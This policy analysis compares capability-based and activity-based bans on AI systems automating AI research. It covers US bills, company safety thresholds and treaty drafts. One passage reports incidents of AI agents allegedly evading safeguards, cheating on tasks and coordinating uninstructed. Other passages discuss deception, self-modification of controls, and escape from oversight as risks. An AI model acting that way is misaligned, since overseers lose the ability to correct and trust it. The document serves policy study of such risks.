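# Capability-based and activity-based bans on automated AI research

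## What automated AI research is and the two ways to ban it

Automated AI research is AI development done by AI systems with little or no human labour, from choosing what to try to testing the finished model. AI companies already use their own models for parts of this work. Some scientists and legislators want governments to intervene before AI can do all of it, because they doubt that people could keep control of the resulting AI.

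A government can ban automated AI research in two ways. A capability-based ban forbids any system that is able to do AI research, even if its owner never uses it that way. An activity-based ban forbids the act of using AI to train or improve AI, whichever system a person uses. A system that can do AI research but is used only for other work would therefore be illegal under the first ban and legal under the second.

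### How developers make a new model

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training program adjusts until the model's outputs come close to what the developers want. Building a model also takes a good deal of work before and after training. If a company wants its next model to be better at fixing bugs in large programs, for example, an AI system can be involved in each step in one of three ways. It can assist a person who does the work and asks for help along the way. It can carry out the step, while a person only sets the task and checks the result. Or it can direct the step, deciding what to do next without a person choosing between the alternatives.

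The work starts with ideas about, for example, why the current model fails on large programs. It might lose track of files it read an hour earlier, or its training might have included too few examples. A system that lists possible causes is assisting. A system that gives a researcher a ranked plan of experiments to pick from is carrying out the step, and one that commits the month's budget to the memory problem is directing it. Researchers call the skill of choosing ideas "research taste". According to a guest post on Noahpinion, an economics newsletter, the evidence on AI's research taste is less clear than the evidence on other parts of the job, but there are signs of fast improvement. The post cites a project in which Anthropic's models proposed and tested hypotheses about an open problem in AI safety. Over five to seven days, the models reached a 97% performance improvement, compared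 with 23% for two human researchers who had a similar amount of time. People had picked the problem, though, so the result is more relevant to carrying out research than to directing it.

Then someone has to write the code for the training program, for spreading the work over thousands of chips, and for reading the results. Here an assisting system finishes lines that a programmer has begun, while one that carries out the step takes a description and returns working, tested code. A directing system would decide which parts of the company's software to rebuild and assign the jobs to other systems. AI has moved far along this scale in a short time. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff wrote their own code in 2021–2023, copied short snippets from chatbots in 2023–2025, and from 2025 worked with agents (AI programs that take actions on their own) that could write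 and edit whole files.

Most experiments are small training runs in which the team compares two small models trained the same way except for one change. An AI system might only read the logs and flag a crash, or it might launch the runs, restart the ones that fail and draw the graphs. A system that stops half of the runs early and gives their chips to a promising one has started to direct the research. This gives it a lot of power, because chips are among a laboratory's scarcest resources.

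To prepare the data, the company gathers text and code, removes duplicates and junk, and makes practice tasks, in this case broken programs with a test that shows whether a repair works. AI can help a person write the filtering code. It can also read and score millions of documents itself, or invent the practice tasks. If AI directed this step, it would choose what the next model learns from.

The main training run comes next. The model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, and is later rewarded for good answers. AI can both monitor the run and grade the answers. An AI monitoring the run is directing if it changes the mix of rewards halfway through on its own judgement.

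The last step is evaluation, which tests a model's skill and safety. A system assists if it writes test questions, and carries out the evaluation if it runs the whole set and reports the scores. It directs the evaluation if its verdict releases the model, or starts work on the next one, and no person could veto that. People probably lose more control by handing over direction of this step than of any of the other five.

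Real projects mix these degrees. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, it said its team had used early versions to improve the training of later ones (quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*). People were still involved in producing each new version. Both OpenAI and Anthropic deny that any of their systems builds its successor alone.

### The loop and the dispute about it

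Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI builds a more capable AI, which then builds a still more capable one. The idea goes back to the English mathematician I. J. Good, who predicted in the 1960s that an "ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", according to an opinion piece in Common Dreams. Some people fear that the process could move too fast for any law or safety test to keep up, and that a fault in one model's goals could pass into its successors without anyone being able to notice. *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of the field, joined scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic in warning that automated AI research could trigger an "intelligence explosion", a runaway rise in capability.

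Whether automated AI research would keep accelerating itself is disputed. If one generation of models takes twelve months to build and each generation halves the time the next one needs, the intervals are 12, 6, 3, 1.5 months and so on, and the total never reaches 24 months, however many generations follow. But if half of the first twelve months is human labour and the other half is waiting for experiments to finish on the chips, every generation still takes six months even after AI eliminates the labour. The pace of progress then doubles once and stays there, unless better models also find ways to learn more from fewer experiments. Useful ideas may also get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

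The evidence so far does not show which of the two pictures is right. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues accept that there is empirical support for rapid progress towards full automation, but find its effect on the overall pace of progress less clear. Others suspect that the companies' claims are salesmanship. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, wrote that the big companies were "all jumping on the 'recursive self-improvement' hype train". Scientific American reported the remark alongside Anthropic's recent confidential filing for a stock market listing.

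### Who wants a ban and who does not

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, has called for a ban on fully autonomous recursive self-improvement. BOL News' *AI pioneer 'Yoshua Bengio' sparks alarm with call to ban AI self-improvement* paraphrases him as saying that AI systems should not be free to develop more capable successors on their own where this could take them beyond meaningful human oversight. On 11 September he posted about incidents in which AI agents allegedly evaded safeguards, cheated on their tasks and coordinated in ways no one had instructed. Four days later he told the news agency AFP that the world must govern AI through "institutions, treaties, and democratic safeguards", in an interview published in The Straits Times as *'Godfather of AI' says humanity is 'losing control' of the technology*. In late November, CBS News' *"We're racing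 towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says* reported his worry that society was not ready for what is coming.

In Congress, the demand comes from the left. On 23 September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas proposed a ban on "superintelligence" and a new Department of Artificial Intelligence (Roll Call, *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Their bill would also halt advanced AI development until federal safety rules exist (Fortune, *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''*, 2026). Sanders made the case again on the Senate floor on 2 December, conceding that AI might turn out well without safeguards from Congress but saying "I would be rather safe than sorry" (Hindustan Times, *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'*). Representative Ro Khanna of California has a separate bill based on what people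 use AI for.

Many others want restraint short of a ban. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in July to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. In *We must pressure AI companies*, Brakel (2026), speaking for the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, called for immediate limits on the use of recursive self-improvement.

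In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not get there first and that the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. But he thinks it would be dangerous for any company to let models build their successors with no human intervention or understanding. He therefore proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could lengthen, during which developers may not use a significantly more capable new model to improve future frontier models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period as an experiment. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds this absurdly short. He calculates that if six more generations separate the present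 from the point of no return, waiting 14 days for each would add a total delay of 84 days. He wants Anthropic to stop, whatever its competitors do.

Some people oppose a ban outright. In Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), Del Schlangen objects that AI already in use has, by the sponsors' own account, the traits that the Sanders–Casar bill would outlaw. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), would rather "open it up and democratize it as much as possible", since a slowdown that binds everyone but the leader increases the leader's power. He adds that if the company with the best model calls for a slowdown, it should make sure its own staff cannot use that model for AI research. In September, President Trump dismissed warnings about AI as "hoaxes".

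Trump's view matters because he can veto a bill. Democrats won both chambers in the November 2026 elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. But overriding a veto takes two thirds of each chamber, which is 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes. Even with every Democrat in favour, a ban that Trump opposed would need about thirty Republicans in the House and eleven in the Senate.

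The Democrats might not all be in favour either. Some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Among the bills on self-improvement, the FRONTIER Act probably has the best chance of passing. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts is reworking it, and it may go forward without its Republican co-author. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, describe a new version that would make companies disclose recursive self-improvement and submit to audits of it. It would not forbid the practice. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reports that Sanders plans to reintroduce his own bill in the session that starts in January.

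### Rule C and Rule A

Reduced to one sentence each, the two kinds of ban look like this.

Rule C (capability): no one may build or hold an AI system that is able to automate AI research.

Rule A (activity): no one may use an AI system to train or improve an AI system.

The two leading American laboratories are split in the same way, and published rival proposals on the same day, 30 November. Amodei's waiting period restricts a use, so it is a temporary and partial Rule A. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* asks for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people", which is the idea behind Rule C, though the cap would rise as safety methods improve. OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* notes that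 the plan gives no figure for the first limit and does not say who would verify it.

How the rules apply to a system depends only on whether it can automate AI research and whether people use it for AI research.

| | People use it for AI research | People use it only for other work |
|---|---|---|
| System able to automate AI research | Both rules forbid this | Rule C forbids this, Rule A allows it |
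| Weaker system | Rule A forbids this, Rule C allows it | Both rules allow this |

Bengio's call, as BOL News reports it, and the practice Amodei considers dangerous both fall entirely in the top left cell, where either rule would satisfy the two men. The choice between the rules matters only in the two cells where their results differ.

An example of the top right cell is a drug company that rents a research-capable system to look for new antibiotics. Rule A allows this. Rule C prohibits the system even though nobody has used it to build AI, so the company also loses any antibiotics it would have found. The argument for Rule C is that the weights themselves are dangerous, because a thief with a copy, a dishonest employee or the system itself could use them for AI research, and a licence for medical work would not physically prevent any of them from doing so.

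The bottom left cell holds the many weaker systems that people use to improve AI. Amodei points out that companies have for years used models to write code that filters data and to make the arithmetic on their chips more efficient. Using a model to write a data filter doesn't threaten human control of the future, yet Rule A as worded forbids it. A defender of Rule A can reply that these tools improve in small steps while people do what the tools can't yet do, so a laboratory could come close to full automation before any single system counted as research-capable. This reply is somewhat persuasive after GPT-5.3-Codex. It also means that a workable Rule A must separate trivial uses from serious ones, and Amodei's version does so by covering only new frontier models with significantly greater capabilities.

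Systems can also move between the cells. If drafters set a low threshold for "able to automate AI research," today's coding agents fall in the top row, which is Schlangen's main complaint. If they set a high one, Rule C may not apply to any existing system. A model can also cross the threshold after its release, with no change to its weights, because someone has found better prompts or connected it to better tools. Moving from the right-hand column to the left is even easier. A bank's coding assistant does so when an employee asks it to tune the bank's fraud-detection model, and under Rule A that employee has broken the law.

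## Bans defined by what a system can do

An inspector could not apply the one-sentence form of Rule C to an actual model. Drafters first have to decide which research tasks count, how well a system must do them, how hard testers may try to bring out its ability, who runs the tests and when, and what people may not do with a system above the threshold. Each choice changes which systems are illegal.

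### The parts of a capability definition

The choice of tasks matters because AI systems are better at some parts of research than others. A system may write excellent training code and still have poor judgement about which experiment to run. A ban based only on coding ability would probably cover most of the coding assistants on sale. If the ban instead applied only to systems that could do every step, from ideas to evaluation, it would allow a system that failed at one step even if that system made all the others many times faster.

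The level of performance has to be set relative to someone, such as an average engineer or the best scientist in a leading laboratory. The definition also needs a success rate and a degree of independence, because a system that finishes half of its week-long projects with an expert correcting it every morning is much less dangerous than one that finishes nine in ten alone. Cost matters too, since a system that matches a researcher but costs twenty times the researcher's salary to run won't replace many researchers.

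Elicitation is the effort that testers put into bringing out a model's best performance, through better prompts, tools or extra training. Suppose a ban covers any system that can complete 50% of a fixed set of research tasks. A model might complete 35% of them with a plain instruction, 55% with software tools and several attempts, and 70% after extra training on similar tasks. The ban would cover this model if the law lets testers use the tools and several attempts, but not if it limits them to the plain instruction. Allowing more elicitation brings the test closer to what a skilled person who stole the model could do with it, but makes more models illegal.

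The law must also say who tests the model. A developer that loses its product if the score is too high has a reason to test less rigorously, while a government office needs staff, computers and access to the weights. Whoever does it, testing can happen only after the model is trained. If holding such a model is a crime, the developer has already committed it before anyone can find out, unless the law allows a period in which to report the model and delete it.

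A capability-based ban has to list the acts it forbids. If it forbids only deployment to customers, a company can still run the system inside its own laboratory, which is where automated AI research would take place. A ban on development doesn't cover copies that already exist, so a full ban also has to forbid holding or transferring the weights.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most prominent bill of this kind is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, or the Sanders–Casar bill. According to The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, Sanders introduced it in the Senate as S. 5493 on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later. Both versions went to committee. The bill would ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI, and forbid a wider class of systems with certain warning traits.

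Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the bill's text defines superintelligence in two ways. The first covers any AI that outperforms people at mental work across most domains or tasks. The second covers any AI that could devise and carry out a plan to destroy or disempower humanity.

Both definitions are hard to turn into a test. A model might beat the average adult at most written exams but lose to a specialist in every subject, so the result depends on which humans the testers choose. It also depends on how they count domains, since mathematics could be one domain or twenty. The ability to disempower humanity is even harder to test because nobody can run the experiment, so testers would have to infer it from smaller abilities.

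The warning traits matter more for automated AI research. Schlangen reports in Reason that the bill calls such a trait a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six, and the first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate the process" of AI research and development. The list also includes the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers and, according to Roll Call, the capacity to "uplift" the design of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify the system's own functions. The bill would bar anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of the six traits.

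The wording of the first trait is broader than Casar's description of it. In the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate republished, he says the bill would halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", which suggests a system that replaces researchers. But the bill would also ban a system that can "greatly accelerate" research by helping researchers who still make every decision.

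Neither verb has a numerical threshold. Schlangen mentions an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because of AI use in research. He thinks people could argue about whether a doubling is "greatly" faster, but that "automate" already covers today's models, because the sponsors wrote in their press release that these models "can automate research to build smarter AI". This is a good point against the sponsors, but it doesn't settle what the law means. A court could read "automate the process" to mean the whole process, which no company claims its models can do alone. A careful drafter would state what share of the work a system must be able to do.

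According to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*, Casar has said that the bill targets recursive self-improvement. The bill uses that term only once and doesn't define it, so it relies on the first warning trait to cover self-improvement. That trait may survive even if the rest of the bill does not. In November, Casar told the podcast *Machine Gods* that he wanted a "skinny bill" against self-improvement alone, which he thought might win some Republican support. When asked how such a ban would work, he pointed to the existing bill.

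#### Systems that someone could easily modify

Three weeks before introducing the bill, Sanders and Casar published a one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, with a different definition. It described superintelligence as a system that "exhibits or can easily be modified to exhibit" abilities that "match or exceed" those of humans across "a broad range" of domains or tasks. Under the definition they released with the bill on 23 September, the system must exceed human performance, rather than match it, across "most domains". That definition omits the words about easy modification, as does Stan's account of the bill text.

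The first two changes narrow the ban. A system that equals people in many fields but surpasses them in few would have met the earlier definition but not the later one. Dropping "can easily be modified" probably matters more. Suppose a company trains a model that is very good at AI research, then trains it further to refuse such requests. Someone who steals the weights might remove the refusals with a little retraining. The September summary covers this model because a thief could easily change it. Under a rule about what a system "displays", the company can argue that its model does not display the ability to do AI research.

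Prosecutors can point to the word "capacity" in the first warning trait, since a model that refuses to do something may still have the capacity to do it. But the word doesn't settle how much work an outsider can put into a model before the resulting ability no longer counts as one it already had. "Easily" didn't settle this either. Retraining a model for a few hundred dollars is easy and a new training run costing tens of millions is not, but many modifications fall between the two. A drafter who wanted to restore the phrase could set a budget, for example by counting any ability that a competent team could bring out with 1% of the model's original training cost.

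#### Acts, penalties and testers

The bill's strongest part is its list of forbidden acts. Besides possession and funding, it covers deployment "internally or externally", so a company could not keep a research-capable system for its own staff. For superintelligence, the forbidden acts include acquiring and distributing a system, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The bill's effect on customers is less clear. A drug company that rents access to a model over the internet doesn't hold the weights, but it may be deploying the system, and its fees arguably fund the system.

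Individuals who recklessly break certain provisions could go to prison for up to 20 years, and others could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. Recklessness in criminal law usually means knowing of a serious risk and taking it anyway. The bill would therefore apply to a manager who had good reason to expect a training run to produce a research-capable system, even if the manager hoped it wouldn't. Under what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", a company could lose its authorisation to operate, along with intellectual property and assets connected to the violation.

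The new department would do the testing. Developers would have to submit plans before they start, and advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) also reports. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) adds that companies would have to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure. The department could order a company to disconnect a system from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative. This would give testers more access to commercial AI than they have ever had. But the sponsors' summaries contain no list of tests, passing score or rule on elicitation, so the department would have to create all three.

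It would also have to decide what happens to a developer that finds a warning trait in its own model. The sponsors want the department to "supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities", which assumes that a company can keep such a system while fixing it. But possessing a system with a warning trait is forbidden. Without an explicit exception for companies that report promptly, the law would give developers a reason not to test their models for warning traits.

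Another Senate bill, S. 2938, would set up a testing programme. The text on Congress.wiki provides for independent third-party assessments and blind evaluations, as far as these are feasible. Each participating company would receive a formal report on the risks found in its system. The programme would also help Congress determine whether the systems could reach superintelligence. Congress would learn what the tests can measure before it decided on a ban, but companies would keep building in the meantime.

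### Training compute as a stand-in for ability

For the pause, the drafters avoided measuring ability by using training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations, such as multiplications, used to train a system. The Standard reports that the House bill generally counts a system as advanced if its training used at least 10²⁵ integer or floating-point operations. If 10,000 chips each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, together they perform 10¹⁹ per second and reach the threshold after a million seconds, or a little under twelve days.

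The pause would start at once and last until the department was fully staffed and had set its rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system (fine-tuning is further training of a finished model), and companies could not deploy unreleased covered systems. Afterwards, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

Compute is attractive to drafters because a company can estimate it before training begins, from the number of chips and the days it plans to use them. Two inspectors with the same records should get nearly the same total, which doesn't depend on how well they elicit the model's abilities. Compute is used as a sign of ability because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models.

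The relationship between compute and ability is loose and changes over time. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be matched in two years with about 1.1 × 10²⁴, far below a threshold of 10²⁵. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a large one, giving it much of the large model's ability with a fraction of the compute. Better tools can raise a model's ability after its release without adding any training operations. The threshold could also cover models that are useless for AI research, such as one that forecasts weather or generates video.

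The secretary of the new department would adjust the threshold every year. Better training methods are a reason to lower it, because they produce a stronger model from the same amount of compute. The growing size of ordinary commercial models is a reason to raise it, because the department would otherwise have to review more and more of them. S. 2938 starts ten times higher, at more than 10²⁶ operations, according to the summary on Congress Docket, and would let the Secretary of Energy propose a different definition, subject to the approval of Congress. The same model, trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, would therefore count as advanced under one bill but not the other.

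A compute threshold also misses most experiments, which are small training runs well below 10²⁵ operations. During the pause, a research-capable system that its developer had already released could keep running such experiments, as long as nobody modified it or used it to train a model above the threshold. Only the ban on warning traits would make that system illegal. The department could reasonably use compute to choose which models to examine, but compute is a poor guide to which ones are dangerous.

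### The AI companies' own thresholds

AI companies have been trying to define dangerous research ability for longer than Congress has. OpenAI warned in its 2023 safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, of a model that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. This explains the concern but gives testers nothing to measure.

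By 2025 the three leading American developers had set more specific thresholds, OpenAI in a revised version of its framework, Anthropic in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and Google DeepMind in its Frontier Safety Framework. Each company defined some thresholds by what a model can do and others by its effect on the pace of progress. The companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, so current thresholds may differ.

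| Company (2025 version) | Threshold stated as an ability | Threshold stated as an effect |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A research agent that is better than human scientists | A new generation of model in about a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months |
| Anthropic | Doing the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely | Two years of average 2018–2024 progress, measured in chips and better methods combined, within one year |
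| Google DeepMind | Doing all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at about the same cost | AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate |

OpenAI also had a lower threshold, called High, for a model that helps each of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career engineer working for them would. Both OpenAI thresholds in the table were for a higher level, called Critical, and meeting either one was enough to reach it.

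Anthropic's entry-level researcher threshold specifies a job, a level and a degree of independence, which the Sanders–Casar definition does not. Testers could therefore give a model the tasks that a new employee gets and compare the results. But the threshold doesn't specify how much elicitation to use, and an outsider would need to know what work Anthropic's new employees do. A law would need a standard that doesn't depend on one company's hiring.

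The companies' documents differ from the bill mainly in what happens once a model crosses a threshold. Usually the company must add safeguards, such as stronger protection of the weights against theft, and may then continue. The strictest promises do involve stopping. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's Senate office, quotes OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" and Meta's to "stop development" if their technology went beyond what they could operate safely. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023 but dropped the pledge to pause in its February 2026 rewrite. Even these promises required a company to stop only until it judged its own safeguards good enough.

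The Random Archivist's *2027*, a personal newsletter and so a weak source, reports that OpenAI classified its model Astra 6.2 as High for AI self-improvement in November 2026. OpenAI's framework requires extra safeguards for a model with that rating, but under the Sanders–Casar bill the rating could serve as evidence that the company possessed an illegal system.

Another difficulty is that a threshold stated as an effect depends on the company as well as the model. Suppose a project takes one laboratory 60 days of coding and 40 days of waiting for experiments to finish on its chips. A new model cuts the coding to 10 days, so the project takes 50 days instead of 100 and research is twice as fast. A second laboratory has twice as many chips, so it waits only 20 days. The same model cuts its project from 80 days to 30, which makes its research almost 2.7 times as fast. A ban on models that make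 research at least 2.5 times as fast would prohibit this model only in the second laboratory, although the weights are identical.

An effect also shows up only after people have used the system for research, when the dangerous activity has already happened. Woodhouse argues in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic has largely met its own definition of recursive self-improvement, because it acknowledged that its pace of progress could be twice what it was in 2024–2025. If he is right, the company crossed that line while using its models for ordinary work. Detecting the effect this late is tolerable for a company that wants to know when to tighten its security, but much less suitable for a law meant to prevent the acceleration.

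People fear that AI research will accelerate, but a model can pass every test of research ability without making research faster if chips are the real limit. In a capability-based ban, measures of research speed are probably best used to check the ability tests. If research speeds up sharply while the tests show nothing unusual, the tests are missing something.

### Naming the dangerous abilities in advance

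The Sanders–Casar bill could have simply banned superintelligence. In *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, Katalina, a lawyer who writes on the AI safety forum LessWrong, explains why this would fail. She discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, and proposals to ban any AI that could lead to human extinction. If the law defines the banned system only by the catastrophe, she argues, nobody can show that a system is banned until the catastrophe happens, and then no one is left to enforce the law. Legislators must therefore name and ban the abilities that make a catastrophe possible. She suggests, for example, the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources on a large scale, or deceive people systematically.

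She also wants the line to be precise, because companies hire lawyers to find out how close to it they can go. She compares this to tax law. Multinational companies arrange their affairs to stay just inside the law and avoid, she estimates, perhaps 80% of the tax it was meant to collect. A country can survive that, but a ban on extinction-level AI would fail if companies avoided it 80% of the time. She expects that if experts don't define the dangerous abilities, policymakers will fall back on compute because it is easy to measure, and companies will then design their models to stay just under the limit. For example, a company could stop a training run at 9.9 × 10²⁴ operations to avoid a limit of 10²⁵.

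Her model is nuclear arms control, which works with quantities such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that carry 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres. The comparison is looser than she suggests, because none of these figures is the limit in a ban. International inspectors use the kilogram figures to plan their checks, and the missile figure comes from an export-control arrangement. They do show that enforcement is much easier when officials can weigh the dangerous material. Research ability has no comparable measure, and two honest teams can get different scores when they test the same AI system.

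The Sanders–Casar bill follows about half of her advice. It names precursor abilities, and it threatens individuals with prison, which addresses her worry that AI laws will rely on fines that companies treat as a business expense. But it gives no figures for any of the abilities. It also requires recklessness, while she wants strict liability, under which a violator is guilty whatever they knew or intended. Strict liability would remove the excuse that a company never tested its model. Combined with a vague definition and a 20-year sentence, though, it could send an engineer to prison for an ability that nobody knew how to detect when the model was trained, so harsher penalties need more precise definitions.

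The main objection to banning precursors is that any strong general model has the abilities on the list, and defining those abilities more precisely doesn't answer it. AI research consists of programming, statistics, reading papers, planning experiments and finding out why something failed. A system that is good at all of these for cancer research is likely to be good at them for AI research too. The other traits have the same problem to varying degrees. A model that can find security holes for a bank can also find them for an attacker, and a model that can play a convincing villain in a story can also write convincing lies.

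Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems. Tom's Guide likewise says it would not automatically prohibit every existing chatbot. Both statements can be true of the pause, since many models fall below its threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They are harder to reconcile with the ban on warning traits, which applies to systems of any size that have even one of the traits.

Supporters could propose that developers remove only the dangerous ability, but this is much less promising for AI research than for weapons. A developer might limit a model's weapons abilities by leaving specialised material on dangerous viruses out of the training data, and lose little else. AI research relies on the same skills that customers pay for. A model that could not debug a training program would probably be bad at debugging other programs too.

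The remaining option, a high threshold, would exempt today's coding tools and most of the medical uses that Casar wants to keep. But the ban would apply only once a developer had a system close to full automation, and the developer would need a good test to know that it had one.

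## Bans defined by what AI is used for

An inspector enforcing an activity-based ban has to establish what people did with a model, but doesn't have to measure what the model can do. Rule A, which forbids using an AI system to train or improve an AI system, is too vague for that. Suppose an engineer at a hospital asks a chatbot for a short program that removes duplicate X-rays from a collection, and a colleague later uses the collection to train a model to spot fractures. Whether anyone has broken Rule A depends on whether cleaning data counts as training, whether the chatbot and the fracture detector both count as AI, which of the two colleagues is responsible, and whether it matters that the engineer read the program before running it.

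### What an activity definition has to specify

A usable definition has five parts: the actor, the act, the tool, what the act improves, and how much human involvement makes the act lawful.

The actor in a ban is whoever the law can punish. If the ban applies only to people who "use" AI, it may miss training runs that an agent starts without being asked, so the law should make companies responsible for what their agents do. Drafters could make inspections easier by naming only the largest laboratories, but a laboratory could then pay a small contractor to do the forbidden work.

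A ban could describe the forbidden act as using AI to "train" AI systems, which is fairly clear but leaves out most of the research, or to "improve" them, which covers more but depends on the result. If a researcher tests 20 changes that an AI proposed and one works, a law against only successful improvement would make that one experiment a crime and the other 19 legal, and she could not have known in advance which one would break the law. Forbidding attempts solves this problem, but then the law also needs to consider purpose. For example, an engineer who uses AI to speed up a mathematics library that both game studios and AI laboratories use has made AI training faster without trying to.

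How a ban defines AI matters because the term can mean almost any clever program. For years, developers have used simple programs that try hundreds of training settings and keep the best. If the ban covers these, it outlaws methods that nobody thought dangerous. If it covers only language models, it may miss whatever replaces them.

The thing improved could be the same system, its successor, or any model at all, including the fracture detector. It could also be the ordinary programs that usually surround a language model, which give it instructions, let it use tools and check its answers. A model can become much better at its tasks by rewriting those programs, without any change to its weights. Drafters also have to decide whether safety work counts, since training a model to refuse dangerous requests makes it better in one sense.

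Human involvement is the hardest part to define, because a person's role in research can range from writing every line of code to clicking a button once a month.

### Four texts compared

In October 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan to stop anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. One of its four safety conditions is "No AIs improving AIs". According to the blogger starship006 (2024), the condition forbids AIs from having "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". It would ban using a language model to train itself by adjusting its own parameters, but people could still legally use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, to write "trivial functions" or correct typos.

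The policy that enforces this condition is in Phase 0, the plan's first phase. It applies only to "found systems", which are AI systems that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation, as opposed to programs that people write. A spam filter is a found system if a training program adjusted its weights until it made few mistakes, but not if a programmer wrote a list of suspicious words. On the most natural reading, the definition restricts both the tool and the thing improved, so the policy would forbid using one trained model to improve another.

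The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, issued a statement in Beijing in March 2024 that set out several red lines for AI. Bengio was among the signatories. One red line is that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or create new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance.

Representative Ro Khanna summarized his Human Control Over AI Act for CNBC in late September 2026. He does not appear to have introduced the bill yet, and no text seems to be public, so press accounts are the only source for its terms. According to *Ro Khanna plans a bill to ban self-improving AI, CNBC reports* (Stan, 2026), the bill would ban models that recursively improve themselves, or that change their own core objectives, containment or shutdown controls without human involvement. The ban would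 last until federal guardrails exist and a new agency approves the activity.

The broadest text is Article VIII of a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. The draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by two of MIRI's leaders. Article VIII restricts research by subject, whether people or machines do it. The subjects are better methods for making frontier models, training methods that work on scattered or consumer hardware, kinds of AI other than machine learning, advances in making AI chips, and better chip designs. A new international agency would classify each restricted project as either Controlled, meaning governments monitor it, or Banned.

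| | *A Narrow Path* | Beijing statement | Human Control Over AI Act (press accounts) | MIRI's Article VIII |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | Everyone in a country that adopts the policy | No one in law, since it is a statement by scientists | AI companies, mainly the largest American ones | Governments, which must stop everyone under their authority |
| Act | Playing a major role in research that improves AI | Self-copying, self-improvement, or creating a new AI of similar or greater ability | Recursive self-improvement, or changing a model's own objectives or controls | Research on any of five subjects |
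| Tool | Trained models | Any AI system | An AI model | Any tool or none |
| Thing improved | Trained models | The system itself or a new one | The model itself | Methods, chips and other kinds of AI |
| What makes it lawful | The AI's role is minor | People approve and assist | Guardrails exist and the agency approves | The agency classes the research as Controlled |

#### Whether the texts ban an act or an ability

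The Beijing statement and Khanna's bill are both close to the line between the two kinds of ban. The Beijing statement concerns what a system should be "able" to do, which sounds like Rule C, but it covers only what the system can do without people. It therefore limits the system's access as much as its skill. A laboratory might comply while keeping a model that is very good at AI research, provided that it locks the model out of the chips and code the model would need to act alone.

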